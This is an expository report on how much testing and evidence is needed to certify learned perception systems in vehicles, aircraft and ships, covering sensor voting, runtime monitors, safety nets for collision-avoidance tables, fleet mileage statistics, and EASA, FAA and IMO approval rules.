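Berk and colleagues study three identical sensors combined by majority vote, so the system fails when at least two are wrong in the same 0.05-second measurement cycle. The target is again one error in 10 million hours. If the sensors always fail together, each needs 19.2 million hours of failure-free testing, the same as a single sensor. If they fail independently, each needs only 40 hours. If the correlation between their failures is 0.0001 or less, each needs at most 5,900 hours.

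When errors are rare, the correlation between two sensors' errors is roughly the probability that one sensor is wrong when the other is. A correlation of 0.0001 therefore means that the sensors share only about 1 error in 10,000. Nobody could check that with 40 hours of testing, or even 5,900, because a good sensor would make few errors or none in that time. Berk and colleagues expect that demonstrating a low correlation will probably take more testing, but they don't say how much.

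The 40-hour figure also holds only if each error lasts a single cycle. Rain on a lens can blind a camera for seconds, which gives the other sensors more time to fail while it is blind. Repeating the calculation with five-second periods raises the test length from 40 to about 390 hours, even if the errors begin independently. Berk and colleagues model errors that last several cycles in one sensor, but their calculation for three sensors compares single cycles.

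The rule for combining detectors also affects false alarms. A vehicle that reacts when either of two detectors reports an object could have up to twice as many false alarms as a vehicle with one detector. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but the vehicle would then miss every object that either detector misses. A majority vote among three detectors is a compromise. Berk and colleagues note that real systems usually combine sensor data in more complicated ways.

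### Checking the output while the vehicle is moving

A runtime monitor checks a model during operation and triggers a fallback, such as abandoning a landing, when it detects a likely failure. If the model fails with probability $p$ and the monitor misses a share $m$ of those failures, undetected failures occur with probability $p \times m$. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of failures therefore reduces undetected failures by a factor of 100, but detection helps only if the vehicle can still respond safely after the alarm.

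Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, designed a monitor for a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in an image and predicts how uncertain each coordinate is.
2. A program calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners and the runway's known dimensions.
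3. It works out where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's output.
4. If the differences are too large for the predicted uncertainty, the monitor rejects the result.

The fourth step adapts a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. It can catch an error even when the network is confident, because misplaced corners may not match any possible view of a real runway.

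Valentin and colleagues used a public collection of runway images, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. The three versions of their network located corners with an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels and processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. To test the monitor, they shifted the positions used for the far end of the runway by 184 metres. This produced clearly larger inconsistencies than the ordinary predictions did.

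This shows that the monitor can detect one kind of large error, but the paper doesn't report a rate of missed alarms. Even if the monitor had caught that error in all 1,261 images, and the images were independent, the upper bound on the rate of missed alarms would be 0.24 per cent, and only for that error. The rate could be different for a corner that is five pixels off or a runway partly hidden by snow.

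This method cannot catch some errors. The four corners provide eight coordinates, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves two independent checks. If the network moves all four corners in a way that matches another possible position, the monitor does not detect the error. For example, it could accept the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions. Valentin and colleagues warn that the method gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when the correlation is perfect.

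Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through. If the threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 images and the network processes 30 images a second, a false alarm would occur about every 33 seconds, assuming independent errors. The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimates are. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing theirs by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If the estimates were too small by that much, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 120.

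To measure how often a monitor misses a model's failures, developers need cases in which the model has failed. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 10 per cent takes at least 29 failures, even if it detects every one. If the model fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 encounters. Artificial failures are much easier to produce, but developers have to show that they resemble real ones.

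A monitor for traffic has no equivalent of the known runway shape. When a detector misses an aircraft, there may be no output to check. The monitor then needs another source of information, such as radar or an earlier track of the same aircraft, and that source may fail at the same time as the detector.

### Storing the correct answer for every known error

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) avoids missed alarms in a different way, by finding all of a network's errors before use. The paper applies this method to simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid a collision. ACAS X already has the other aircraft's position and movement and only has to choose an instruction, such as to climb or turn left.

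Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a large table that holds the correct instruction for every combination of inputs on a grid. They then ran the networks on every grid point and stored each error in a second table, called the safety net. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network's answer only if it finds no entry.

| | Horizontal instructions | Vertical instructions |
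|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size of networks and safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point, whatever the networks' error rate. It takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per answer on a workstation, and the collision-avoidance system updates once a second. Between grid points, the software uses the instruction for the nearest one, which is not guaranteed to be right for the actual position.

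Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes with a table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but that table is for a fuller version of the system. For the simplified versions, one byte per grid point could store the correct instruction directly, so the tables would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the networks and safety nets together. Compression could still be worthwhile for the full system, which they estimate has up to about 1.2 billion states in each part, but they have not built a safety net of that size.

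The method needs a complete list of possible inputs and the right answer for each, and a camera detector has neither. A single greyscale image of 2448 by 2048 pixels has about five million pixel values, so nobody could test all the possible images. Developers could store the correct answers for known failures, but a slightly different image of the same aircraft would not match the stored one. A safety net can help assure the software that chooses a manoeuvre, but if the detector reports the wrong position, that software will choose the right manoeuvre for the wrong position.

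### What a fleet's mileage can show

Vehicles in service operate in the real mix of weather, roads and traffic, and a large fleet can collect far more miles than any test programme. Waymo launched its first commercial robotaxi service in December 2018, according to Zhao and colleagues. The conclusions a fleet's record can support depend on the type of crash and the number of miles driven.

The table below uses Kalra and Paddock's US rates for 2013. It gives the largest number of injuries and deaths that a fleet could have while still showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below that of human drivers. Like their calculation, it treats each injury or death as an independent event.

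| Miles in service | Injuries expected at the human rate | Most injuries allowed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Most deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.7 | 2 | 0.1 | Too few miles |
| 100 million | 77 | 62 | 1.1 | Too few miles |
| 275 million | 212 | 187 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 770 | 724 | 10.9 | 5 |

A fleet with 100 million miles could therefore provide strong evidence of fewer injuries, but it could not show a lower death rate, even if nobody had died. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 34 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths plausible, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion, because a car could avoid many minor collisions and still fail to avoid the rare ones at high speed.

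The comparison also has to be fair. The national rates include crashes on motorways, in old cars and by drunk drivers, while robotaxis may be new cars driving on selected city streets. Police reports omit many minor crashes by human drivers, whereas an automated car's sensors may record every contact. An operator such as Waymo has detailed data to correct for these differences, but also a commercial interest in the result. Independent researchers can choose their own comparison group, although they may still depend on the company for mileage data. An analysis by company staff is more convincing if outsiders can repeat it from published data.

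Some researchers have used disengagements, when a person takes over from the automated system, because these are more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues list several such studies of California records. In one, researchers found that disengagements were becoming less frequent and took this as a sign of growing reliability. Some of the researchers on Zhao's paper had earlier analysed Waymo's disengagements up to 2019 and found that the predictions depended heavily on the statistical model. Disengagements can also become less frequent because routes are easier or test drivers wait longer before taking over.

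Past mileage becomes weaker evidence about a vehicle when its software changes. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles, but only 3 million with its latest software. Even without an injury, those 3 million miles are fewer than the 3.9 million needed to show an injury rate no higher than the human one. To use the earlier mileage, the operator has to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. If it has 95 per cent confidence in the old version and 90 per cent confidence that the update did no harm, the guaranteed confidence in the new version is only 85 per cent, treating both figures as probabilities.

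A new city changes the operational profile. If only 0.1 per cent of the 100 million miles were in snow, the record would include just 100,000 snowy miles. Human drivers would average less than one-tenth of an injury over that distance, so the absence of injuries would be almost no evidence of how the car performs in a snowy city. New road layouts and local driving habits could limit the record's relevance in a similar way, even in the same weather.

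Crash rates also measure the whole vehicle. Another driver may brake in time after the detector misses a car, or the planner may leave enough room that the error does no harm. To measure the detector itself, an operator could have people label a random sample of encounters from the fleet's recordings. If 1,000 vehicles each met one relevant object per hour, they would record 30,000 encounters in 30 hours. Most would share the same season and weather, so the sample would have to cover many months to represent a year of operation.

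## How does aviation certification treat learned perception?

Before an aircraft can carry a camera system that finds other traffic, an aviation authority has to approve the system's design. The authority first considers what would happen if the system failed. The worse the consequences, the more rarely the system may fail and the more carefully the developer has to build it. Authorities developed these rules for equipment that engineers specify in detail, and are still working out how to apply them to a model trained on images.

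### Who approves the design

EASA approves the designs of aircraft and their equipment in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same in the United States. Under an agreement between them, each can accept the other's findings, so a manufacturer usually doesn't have to prove everything twice.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes EASA as writing general guidance for learned systems before it approves the first applications, and the FAA as working through individual applications and planning to generalise later. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, and they warn that two different processes could make learned systems too expensive to certify. Manufacturers would benefit from a single process, but the two approaches require developers to prove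 different things.

### How severity sets a failure rate

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways a function can fail and classify each by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. For large aeroplanes, European and US guidance assigns each class a probability target and a development assurance level.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level | Failure-free encounters needed if one occurs every 100 hours |
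|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 30 million |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 300,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 2,995 |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D | 29 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | None |

The last column, which is not part of the guidance, applies the zero-failure formula to a traffic detector that meets one relevant aircraft every 100 flight hours, on the assumption that every miss causes the failure in question. A detector that missed 4 per cent of encounters would fail once in 2,500 flight hours. That rate is low enough for a minor failure but 40 times too high for a major one.

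The targets also depend on the aircraft. For light single-engine aeroplanes, US guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million hours and accepts level C development for systems that could cause one. The same assurance level can therefore apply to failures with very different consequences.

The numbers in the table may not apply to a learned model. Engineers use them to calculate how often hardware faults will disable a function. Software has no parts that wear out, so it receives an assurance level instead of a failure rate. A learned detector fits neither approach well, because it can miss a measurable share of aircraft even when every part works as designed.

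*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard by the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means the model makes no more errors than its requirements allow. A detector that misses 1 aircraft in 2,000 would then be correct if its requirements allowed 1 miss in 1,000. But someone would still have to estimate its miss rate from a sample, so the statistical problem now applies to the performance requirement instead of the failure target.

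### Why DO-178C does not fit learned weights

The software guidance DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A. Many concern the links from requirements to code and from code to tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run.

Suppose a programmer adds a branch that ignores every aircraft below the horizon. No requirement mentions the branch, so the tests may never run it, in which case the coverage measurement will flag it. A neural network could learn the same behaviour from training data with too few low-flying aircraft, but it would have no separate branch to find. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100 per cent coverage.

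A network's output can also change when developers move it from the computers they trained it on to the much smaller ones on board, because the arithmetic or software may differ.

The missing piece is a way to show that the data and the training have produced a suitable model.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's approach, learning assurance, extends development assurance to a model's data and training. It is meant to show that the model meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

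Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the data and the model, in a joint project in 2020 called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). For a traffic detector, the resulting W runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define the operational domain and derive the detector's requirements from the safety assessment of the whole system.
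2. They collect and label recordings, check them for gaps and errors, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the model and document the whole process, so that an auditor can trace the final version back to its data and settings.
4. They test the trained model on independent data, estimate how well it generalises, and check how it responds to noise and unusual inputs.
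5. They convert the model for the onboard computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test it again on that computer, and then test the whole system against the original requirements.

A separate review checks the data and training during development. If a test fails, the developer may have to return to the data, which is one reason auditors need the documentation from the third step.

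The guidance calls for quantified limits on generalisation error and performance tests on independent data that reflect operational conditions. Generalisation bounds based on training data are usually far too loose for large networks, so in practice most of the evidence has to come from the independent test set.

"Independent" here means only that the test data were not used to build the model. The test cases may still depend on each other, so an authority that wants to verify a miss rate also has to know how many separate flights, days and aircraft the data came from.

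According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, and only if developers train them offline on labelled examples. EASA also does not lower a learned component's assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

EASA's levels of AI, which are easy to confuse with these assurance levels, describe the role of the human. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person who oversees it, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A display that points out traffic to the pilot could be Level 1 AI and still need development to assurance level C.

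### Which EASA documents are binding?

None of EASA's three main documents on the subject is a general law in force.

| Document | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance, without legal force of its own |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft; the comment period ended on 12 August 2026 |
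| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed rules; EASA has yet to respond to comments |

EASA says in Issue 02 that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". However, EASA can refer to it in a certification review item, which records how a project will deal with a particular issue. EASA also says it already applies the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features the existing rules do not cover. An applicant could therefore have to meet parts of Issue 02, even though other developers are free to ignore it.

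Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap, according to EASA (2026). It extends to advanced automation, which matters for perception because a detector becomes more critical if no pilot is looking out of the window. The extension opens the subject for discussion but does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

EASA drafted this Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) in response to the EU's AI Act, and it translates the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation specifications. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments had closed in March and that a second proposal would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA completes both proposals, a company that wants to certify a traffic detector has to agree with the authority on much of the evidence project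 by project.

### What the MLEAP project found

The W-shaped process calls for developers to show that their data are representative and that their model generalises. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out how they could show this. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells tools for verifying neural networks.

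The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools. It tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks. None could isolate even a few of the factors. Most had been designed for other purposes, such as measuring how similar two samples are, and an expert had to interpret what the results implied about the data.

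Galibert and colleagues explain that measuring objectively how representative a dataset is requires knowing the full range of conditions and how often each occurs. A developer who knew this would already have most of the operational profile. Galibert and colleagues also found a trade-off between matching the real proportions and including enough rare cases for the model to learn from.

For moderately sized networks, some of the generalisation bounds gave precise limits on the gap between performance in training and on new data, but for deep networks the bounds were inconclusive. Some common measures of complexity predicted better generalisation for models that generalised worse. The project recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, all of which need data similar to what the model will encounter in operation.

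The project had three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic control radio, with a target of no more than 10 per cent of words wrong;
- finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy;
- reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

None of these involves an onboard camera detecting other aircraft. The damage inspection is the closest, but its target allows one error in 20, and an inspector can examine a doubtful picture for as long as necessary. Galibert and colleagues question what 95 per cent accuracy means without knowing how the errors are distributed.

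ACAS Xu shows how much the number of inputs matters. Each situation is described by a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so engineers can divide the possible situations into cells and measure how many their tests have covered. They can add tests until they cover every cell, or use formal methods to prove that a property holds throughout a cell. Christensen and colleagues checked every point of the tables.

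Covering every cell requires no operational profile, because it leaves no cell untested. There are far too many possible camera images to cover this way, and MLEAP found that for most networks formal methods can prove only local properties, for example that one image keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly. Such a proof is useful evidence of robustness around that image, but it gives little evidence of how the network would handle an aircraft in front of a different cloud. The project's favourable view of formal methods also comes partly from a company that sells them.

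### From single images to a landing approach

The first CoDANN project, in 2020, applied learning assurance to Daedalean's camera system for guiding an aircraft to a runway. The second, in 2021, applied it to the company's traffic detector. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the first project concluded that using neural networks in safety-critical applications is feasible, and the second covered the remaining steps of the W-shaped learning assurance process, including the move to onboard hardware.

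This account is a press release from the two partners, one of which wanted to certify the product. It reports conclusions about the process but gives no miss rate or landing error. The landing system is also one of the worked examples in EASA's Issue 02, which says the examples apply its guidelines only partially. The projects are therefore good evidence that engineers can follow much of the process, but much weaker evidence that a particular detector is reliable enough.

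The FAA also worked with Daedalean to study a neural-network landing aid for small aircraft that might lose satellite navigation. In any such system, a filter combines the network's estimates from many images with information about the aircraft's motion, and the pilot or autopilot uses the filtered position rather than the estimate from a single image.

Suppose that the network's sideways position error is typically 5 metres in a single image, and that the filter averages 30 images. With a correlation $r$ between the errors in any two images, the typical error of the average is

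$$5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 29\,r}{30}}$$

If the errors are independent, the filtered error is about 0.9 metres. But a shadow along the runway edge might shift every estimate in the same direction. If $r$ is 0.5 as a result, the filtered error is 3.6 metres, and averaging more images could never bring it below about 3.5 metres.

A filter built on the assumption of independence would still report an uncertainty of 0.9 metres, a quarter of the true figure. An autopilot or monitor that relied on the reported uncertainty could accept a position it should reject. Filtering works well against a single bad image, because the aircraft cannot move 50 metres sideways in a thirtieth of a second, but it is much less useful against an error that builds up slowly and lasts for most of the approach.

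The developer therefore needs two tests. A test on single images shows whether the network meets its own requirement and helps engineers find its weaknesses. A test on complete approaches shows whether the filtered position stays within its limits, and each approach counts as at most one independent trial. At one landing per flight hour, demonstrating a target of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. The developer could reduce that number only by showing that something else, such as a runtime monitor or a pilot with a clear view, would catch most errors in time.

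### ED-324 and its limit at level C

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, which makes it much easier for them to recognise each other's software approvals. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been trying since 2019 to write an equivalent for machine learning. The document is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

It introduces the machine learning constituent, which combines one or more models with the data processing they need and is assured as one unit. For the traffic detector, the constituent could include the network and the software that prepares its images. Its requirements come from the ordinary safety assessment of the aircraft system, and the existing standards apply to the finished software and hardware. Before that stage, the developer has to ensure that the onboard version will preserve the trained model's performance.

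SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. It covered only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in use. Developers could not use it if the hazard assessment called for a level higher than C. It did not cover information security or human factors.

The draft had received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot, and the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

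Neither of these sources mentions the limit at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. There is no sign that this has changed, so the first edition will probably keep the limit.

EASA wants the draft in time for its own rulemaking, while the FAA objects that it emphasises how developers build a model over how well the finished model performs. That objection matters for sampled tests because a developer could follow a careful process and still have too few independent encounters to support the required miss rate.

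### Does the limit solve the statistical problem?

The limit makes testing much easier. At one encounter every 100 flight hours, a level C detector needs only a hundredth as many failure-free encounters as a level B detector. Keeping learned perception at level C or below also means that, on a large aeroplane, the crew should have a way to recover from even its worst failures.

However, the committee chose the limit because the technology is new, not because it had calculated what a test set can show. Its presentation gives no minimum number of independent tests. Even at level C, the number of test encounters needed can be large. If the detector met an aircraft every hour instead of every 100 hours, and each miss caused a major failure, the permitted miss rate would fall to 1 in 100,000, and the test would need about 300,000 encounters.

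Experience in service will not easily justify raising the limit either. Suppose 1,000 aircraft with the same detector each fly 300 hours a year. Together they would meet about 3,000 relevant aircraft a year, so one year without a miss would support the level C target. Supporting the level B target would take about 100 years, and level A about 10,000 years. These figures assume that someone checks every encounter and that the model never changes.

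The limit therefore postpones the problem for levels A and B. Developers and authorities can meanwhile gain experience with less critical functions, but that experience alone will not supply the missing evidence. A learned detector that replaces the pilot's eyes in an airliner would need either a different kind of proof or an aircraft designed so that a missed detection is not catastrophic. The second option requires proving that redundant sensors rarely fail together, which is difficult, as described earlier.

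### FAA policy and the first products

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency prefers to start with less critical functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service. It wants to keep existing methods wherever they work. Where they don't, it agrees on the evidence with each applicant in an issue paper, which records a certification question and how the applicant will resolve it.

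In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it expects applicants to turn several properties into requirements and then demonstrate them on the deployed system. These include the expected error in use, the statistical confidence in the output, the sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The first two are close to the failure rate and confidence bound that a sampled test can provide. The FAA's approach may therefore put more weight on the size and quality of the test set than a standard based mainly on process would.

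Collins Aerospace was an early applicant with its Recommended Cruise Level function, a level D function that uses a small neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore them. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on an issue paper that sets out how a network of this kind can comply. This is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but the network performs a calculation, not perception. Cofer, one of the three people who describe the project as a success, works for Collins.

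The most advanced perception products in the public record are two traffic detectors from Daedalean, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. They use cameras to find other aircraft and alert the pilot. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking level C approval from both authorities at once, had completed two of four audits, and expected to finish by the end of the year.

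In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve a system that warns of runway overruns first, with traffic detection to follow. In September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for a conference of aviation authorities and named no approved product.

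An approval may still exist, since an authority can approve a product without mentioning it in a conference paper. But the public evidence shows only that two learned traffic detectors were under review at level C, and a company's expected date is weak evidence that it met the date. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, still describes technical uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

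### After entry into service

Approval applies to a particular version of the model on a particular computer. If the developer changes the onboard hardware or the software that runs the model, EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of which evidence is still valid. Retraining changes the model itself, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

The guidance also calls for data recording so that the manufacturer can monitor safety and investigators can reconstruct accidents. EASA advises other authorities to ask how an applicant will detect gradual loss of performance, changes in the input data and unexpected behaviour. Its paper offers these as questions for discussion and sets no numerical threshold for withdrawing a detector from use.

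For a traffic detector, the recordings have to contain more than the detector's output, because that output does not include the aircraft it missed. Transponder data and radar tracks would not reliably reveal small aircraft without transponders, which are the ones a visual detector is most needed to find. People would therefore also have to search a random sample of the recorded images.

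## How does maritime approval treat learned perception?

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires ships to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. On a conventional ship, a person on the bridge does most of this work. A camera system with a learned detector can help that person or take over part of the job. If it takes over part of the job, somebody has to decide whether the ship still has a proper lookout.

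In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships. The code sets no miss rate for a detector and leaves each flag state, the country where a ship is registered, to decide the rate.

### Who approves a camera lookout?

| Body | Its part in the approval |
|---|---|
| IMO | Writes the international rules, but does not approve ships |
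| Flag state | Agrees the criteria with the applicant and approves the ship |
| Classification society | Checks designs and tests, and can issue certificates if the flag state authorises it |
| Coastal state | Decides what it will allow in its own waters |

A classification society is a private organisation that surveys ships and sets technical rules for them. Its approval does not replace a government's. According to IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping*, flag and coastal states have the final responsibility.

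Navigation equipment often gets type approval, which means an authority accepts the design once and the manufacturer can then sell identical units for many ships. This works well when a technician can test the important properties directly. For example, rules in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) call for a yearly test of a ship-tracking transponder's programmed ship data, connections to other sensors and radio signal.

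A technician could also check that a camera works and that its software is the approved version. But whether the detector finds a kayak in low sun depends on where and when the ship sails, and the consequences of a miss depend on who else is watching. Under the new code, approval therefore covers the whole ship for a described operation, and the test plan covers individual systems. A detector that is acceptable on a ship with an officer on the bridge may need much stronger evidence on a ship without one.

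### What the IMO code covers

The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which covers automating the lookout, took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The duty to keep a lookout is still binding under the collision regulations.

The code covers cargo ships under the main international safety convention, SOLAS, when the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships, high-speed cargo craft or passenger ships, so an automated passenger ferry would need a different basis for approval.

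A ship comes under the code only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that adds to or replaces the work of the crew, so better automation alone is not enough. A detector that replaces the officer's watch clearly meets this condition. A detector that only highlights boats on a screen is a less clear case, because the code counts even the gathering and analysis of information as control actions, so the flag state has to decide.

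### A benchmark without a number

Aviation guidance limits major failures to 1 in 100,000 flight hours. The MASS Code instead calls for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The applicant and the flag state agree on how to assess that level, starting from a risk assessment.

The code's definitions do not give a number either. They define an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. Under the code, a navigation system should continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop, but the code sets no minimum detection range, maximum miss rate or limit on false alarms.

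A footnote in the code lists IEC 61508, the electronic safety standard described earlier, among the possible references for risk assessment, so a project could still take a numerical requirement from that standard. If the project used the strictest level in the standard's annex on software with a history of use, and counted each encounter as a demand, it would need 300,000 encounters without a miss. The code does not require projects to do this.

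Comparing whole ships takes account of radar, the crew and the ship's ability to manoeuvre, so nobody has to treat every missed detection as a collision. But the comparison needs a figure for conventional ships, and the code does not give one for how often human lookouts miss other vessels.

### What would show that a detector equals a human lookout?

Testers can run the detector silently on a crewed ship while the officer keeps a normal watch. For each encounter, they record whether the officer and the detector each noticed the other vessel in time. They aim to show that the detector's miss rate is at most slightly higher than the officer's.

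Suppose both have the same true miss rate $p$, and the flag state accepts a difference of up to $\delta$. For 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of success, the number of independent encounters is about

$$n = \left(1.645 + 0.842\right)^2 \, \frac{2p(1-p)(1-r)}{\delta^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the officer's misses and the detector's. A higher correlation makes the comparison easier, because more of the difficult encounters affect both equally.

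| Miss rate of both | Accepted difference | Encounters if $r$ is 0 | Encounters if $r$ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 percentage points | 4,900 | 2,450 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 percentage points | 49,400 | 24,700 |

A ship that has five relevant encounters a day would take about 16 months to reach 2,450 encounters and more than 13 years to reach 24,700. The miss rates behind these totals are invented, and nobody can calculate the real requirement without first measuring how well people perform.

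That measurement is difficult because officers do not normally report when they notice each vessel, and asking them to do so could make them more attentive than usual. The testers also have to decide whether the standard is a rested officer in daylight or a tired one at four in the morning. If both the officer and the detector miss a boat, only another source, such as radar or a position recorded aboard the boat, can show that the boat was there.

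A detector can have the same overall miss rate as the officer but miss more small boats. Suppose each faces 9,000 encounters with ships and 1,000 with small boats. The officer misses 45 ships and 55 small boats, while the detector misses no ships and 100 small boats. Both miss 1 per cent of encounters, but replacing the officer with the detector would nearly double the number of missed small boats. A fair test would therefore set a separate limit on the miss rate for each kind of vessel.

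A lookout must also listen. A camera cannot hear a fog signal, so the ship would need microphones and separate tests for them. A human lookout may also notice a flare or a person in the water. The MASS Code calls for a plan that lets the master help people in distress, but the plan is useful only if somebody or something notices them. If a detector is trained and tested only on vessels, its test results provide no evidence that it would notice a flare or a person in the water.

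### What the tests have to show

The code divides approval into five steps, which can overlap:

1. The applicant describes the intended operation, the basic design and the main risks.
2. The flag state reviews a fuller risk assessment and approves a plan for verification and validation.
3. The applicant carries out the tests and simulations in that plan.
4. The flag state checks the results against the agreed criteria and gives final approval.
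5. The ship enters service under any conditions that the approval imposes.

The test plan should cover high-risk functions, the limits of safe operation, faults, and incorrect or unexpected inputs. Validation should reflect normal, abnormal and adverse real-world conditions. For a camera lookout, this could mean tests in haze, with spray on the lens, and with a frozen image.

The code has no rule on how many recordings a test set needs, where they should come from, how accurate the labels should be or how to separate test voyages from training voyages. Its software principles call for auditable data sources, which would let a flag state examine these points. They also call for explainable software but do not define what that means for a neural network.

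A flag state can ask for more information than the code lists, so one state could demand 3,000 independent encounters while another accepts a few successful voyages. Such differences matter because owners can choose where to register their ships. The code limits this somewhat, since a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new state should issue another only if it is fully satisfied. But according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing autonomous ships.

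The code recommends simulation or model tests before a full-scale trial, and states that simulation should not replace full-scale testing, so an applicant cannot rely entirely on simulated images. These provisions do not specify how to combine the two kinds of evidence, although evidence about dangerous encounters will come mostly from simulation because nobody can safely stage thousands of near collisions.

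For the full-scale trial, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate limited to a stated period and area. The applicant should add protection during the trial, for example by keeping a crew on board a ship that will later sail without one. A three-month trial with five relevant encounters a day would give about 450 encounters. Even if all of them are independent and the detector misses none, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 0.7 per cent. The result also covers only one area and one season.

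The final certificate nevertheless declares that the ship's autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". This judgement is about the ship in its approved operation, and readers cannot infer a detector's miss rate from it.

### What classification societies add

DNV, a Norwegian classification society, published its first guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018 and has since updated it with lessons from projects. The guideline, DNV-CG-0264, builds on the same IMO guidance for approving alternative designs as the MASS Code. DNV uses it in agreement with flag states and acts as a third-party verifier, aiming to make these ships at least as safe as conventional ones.

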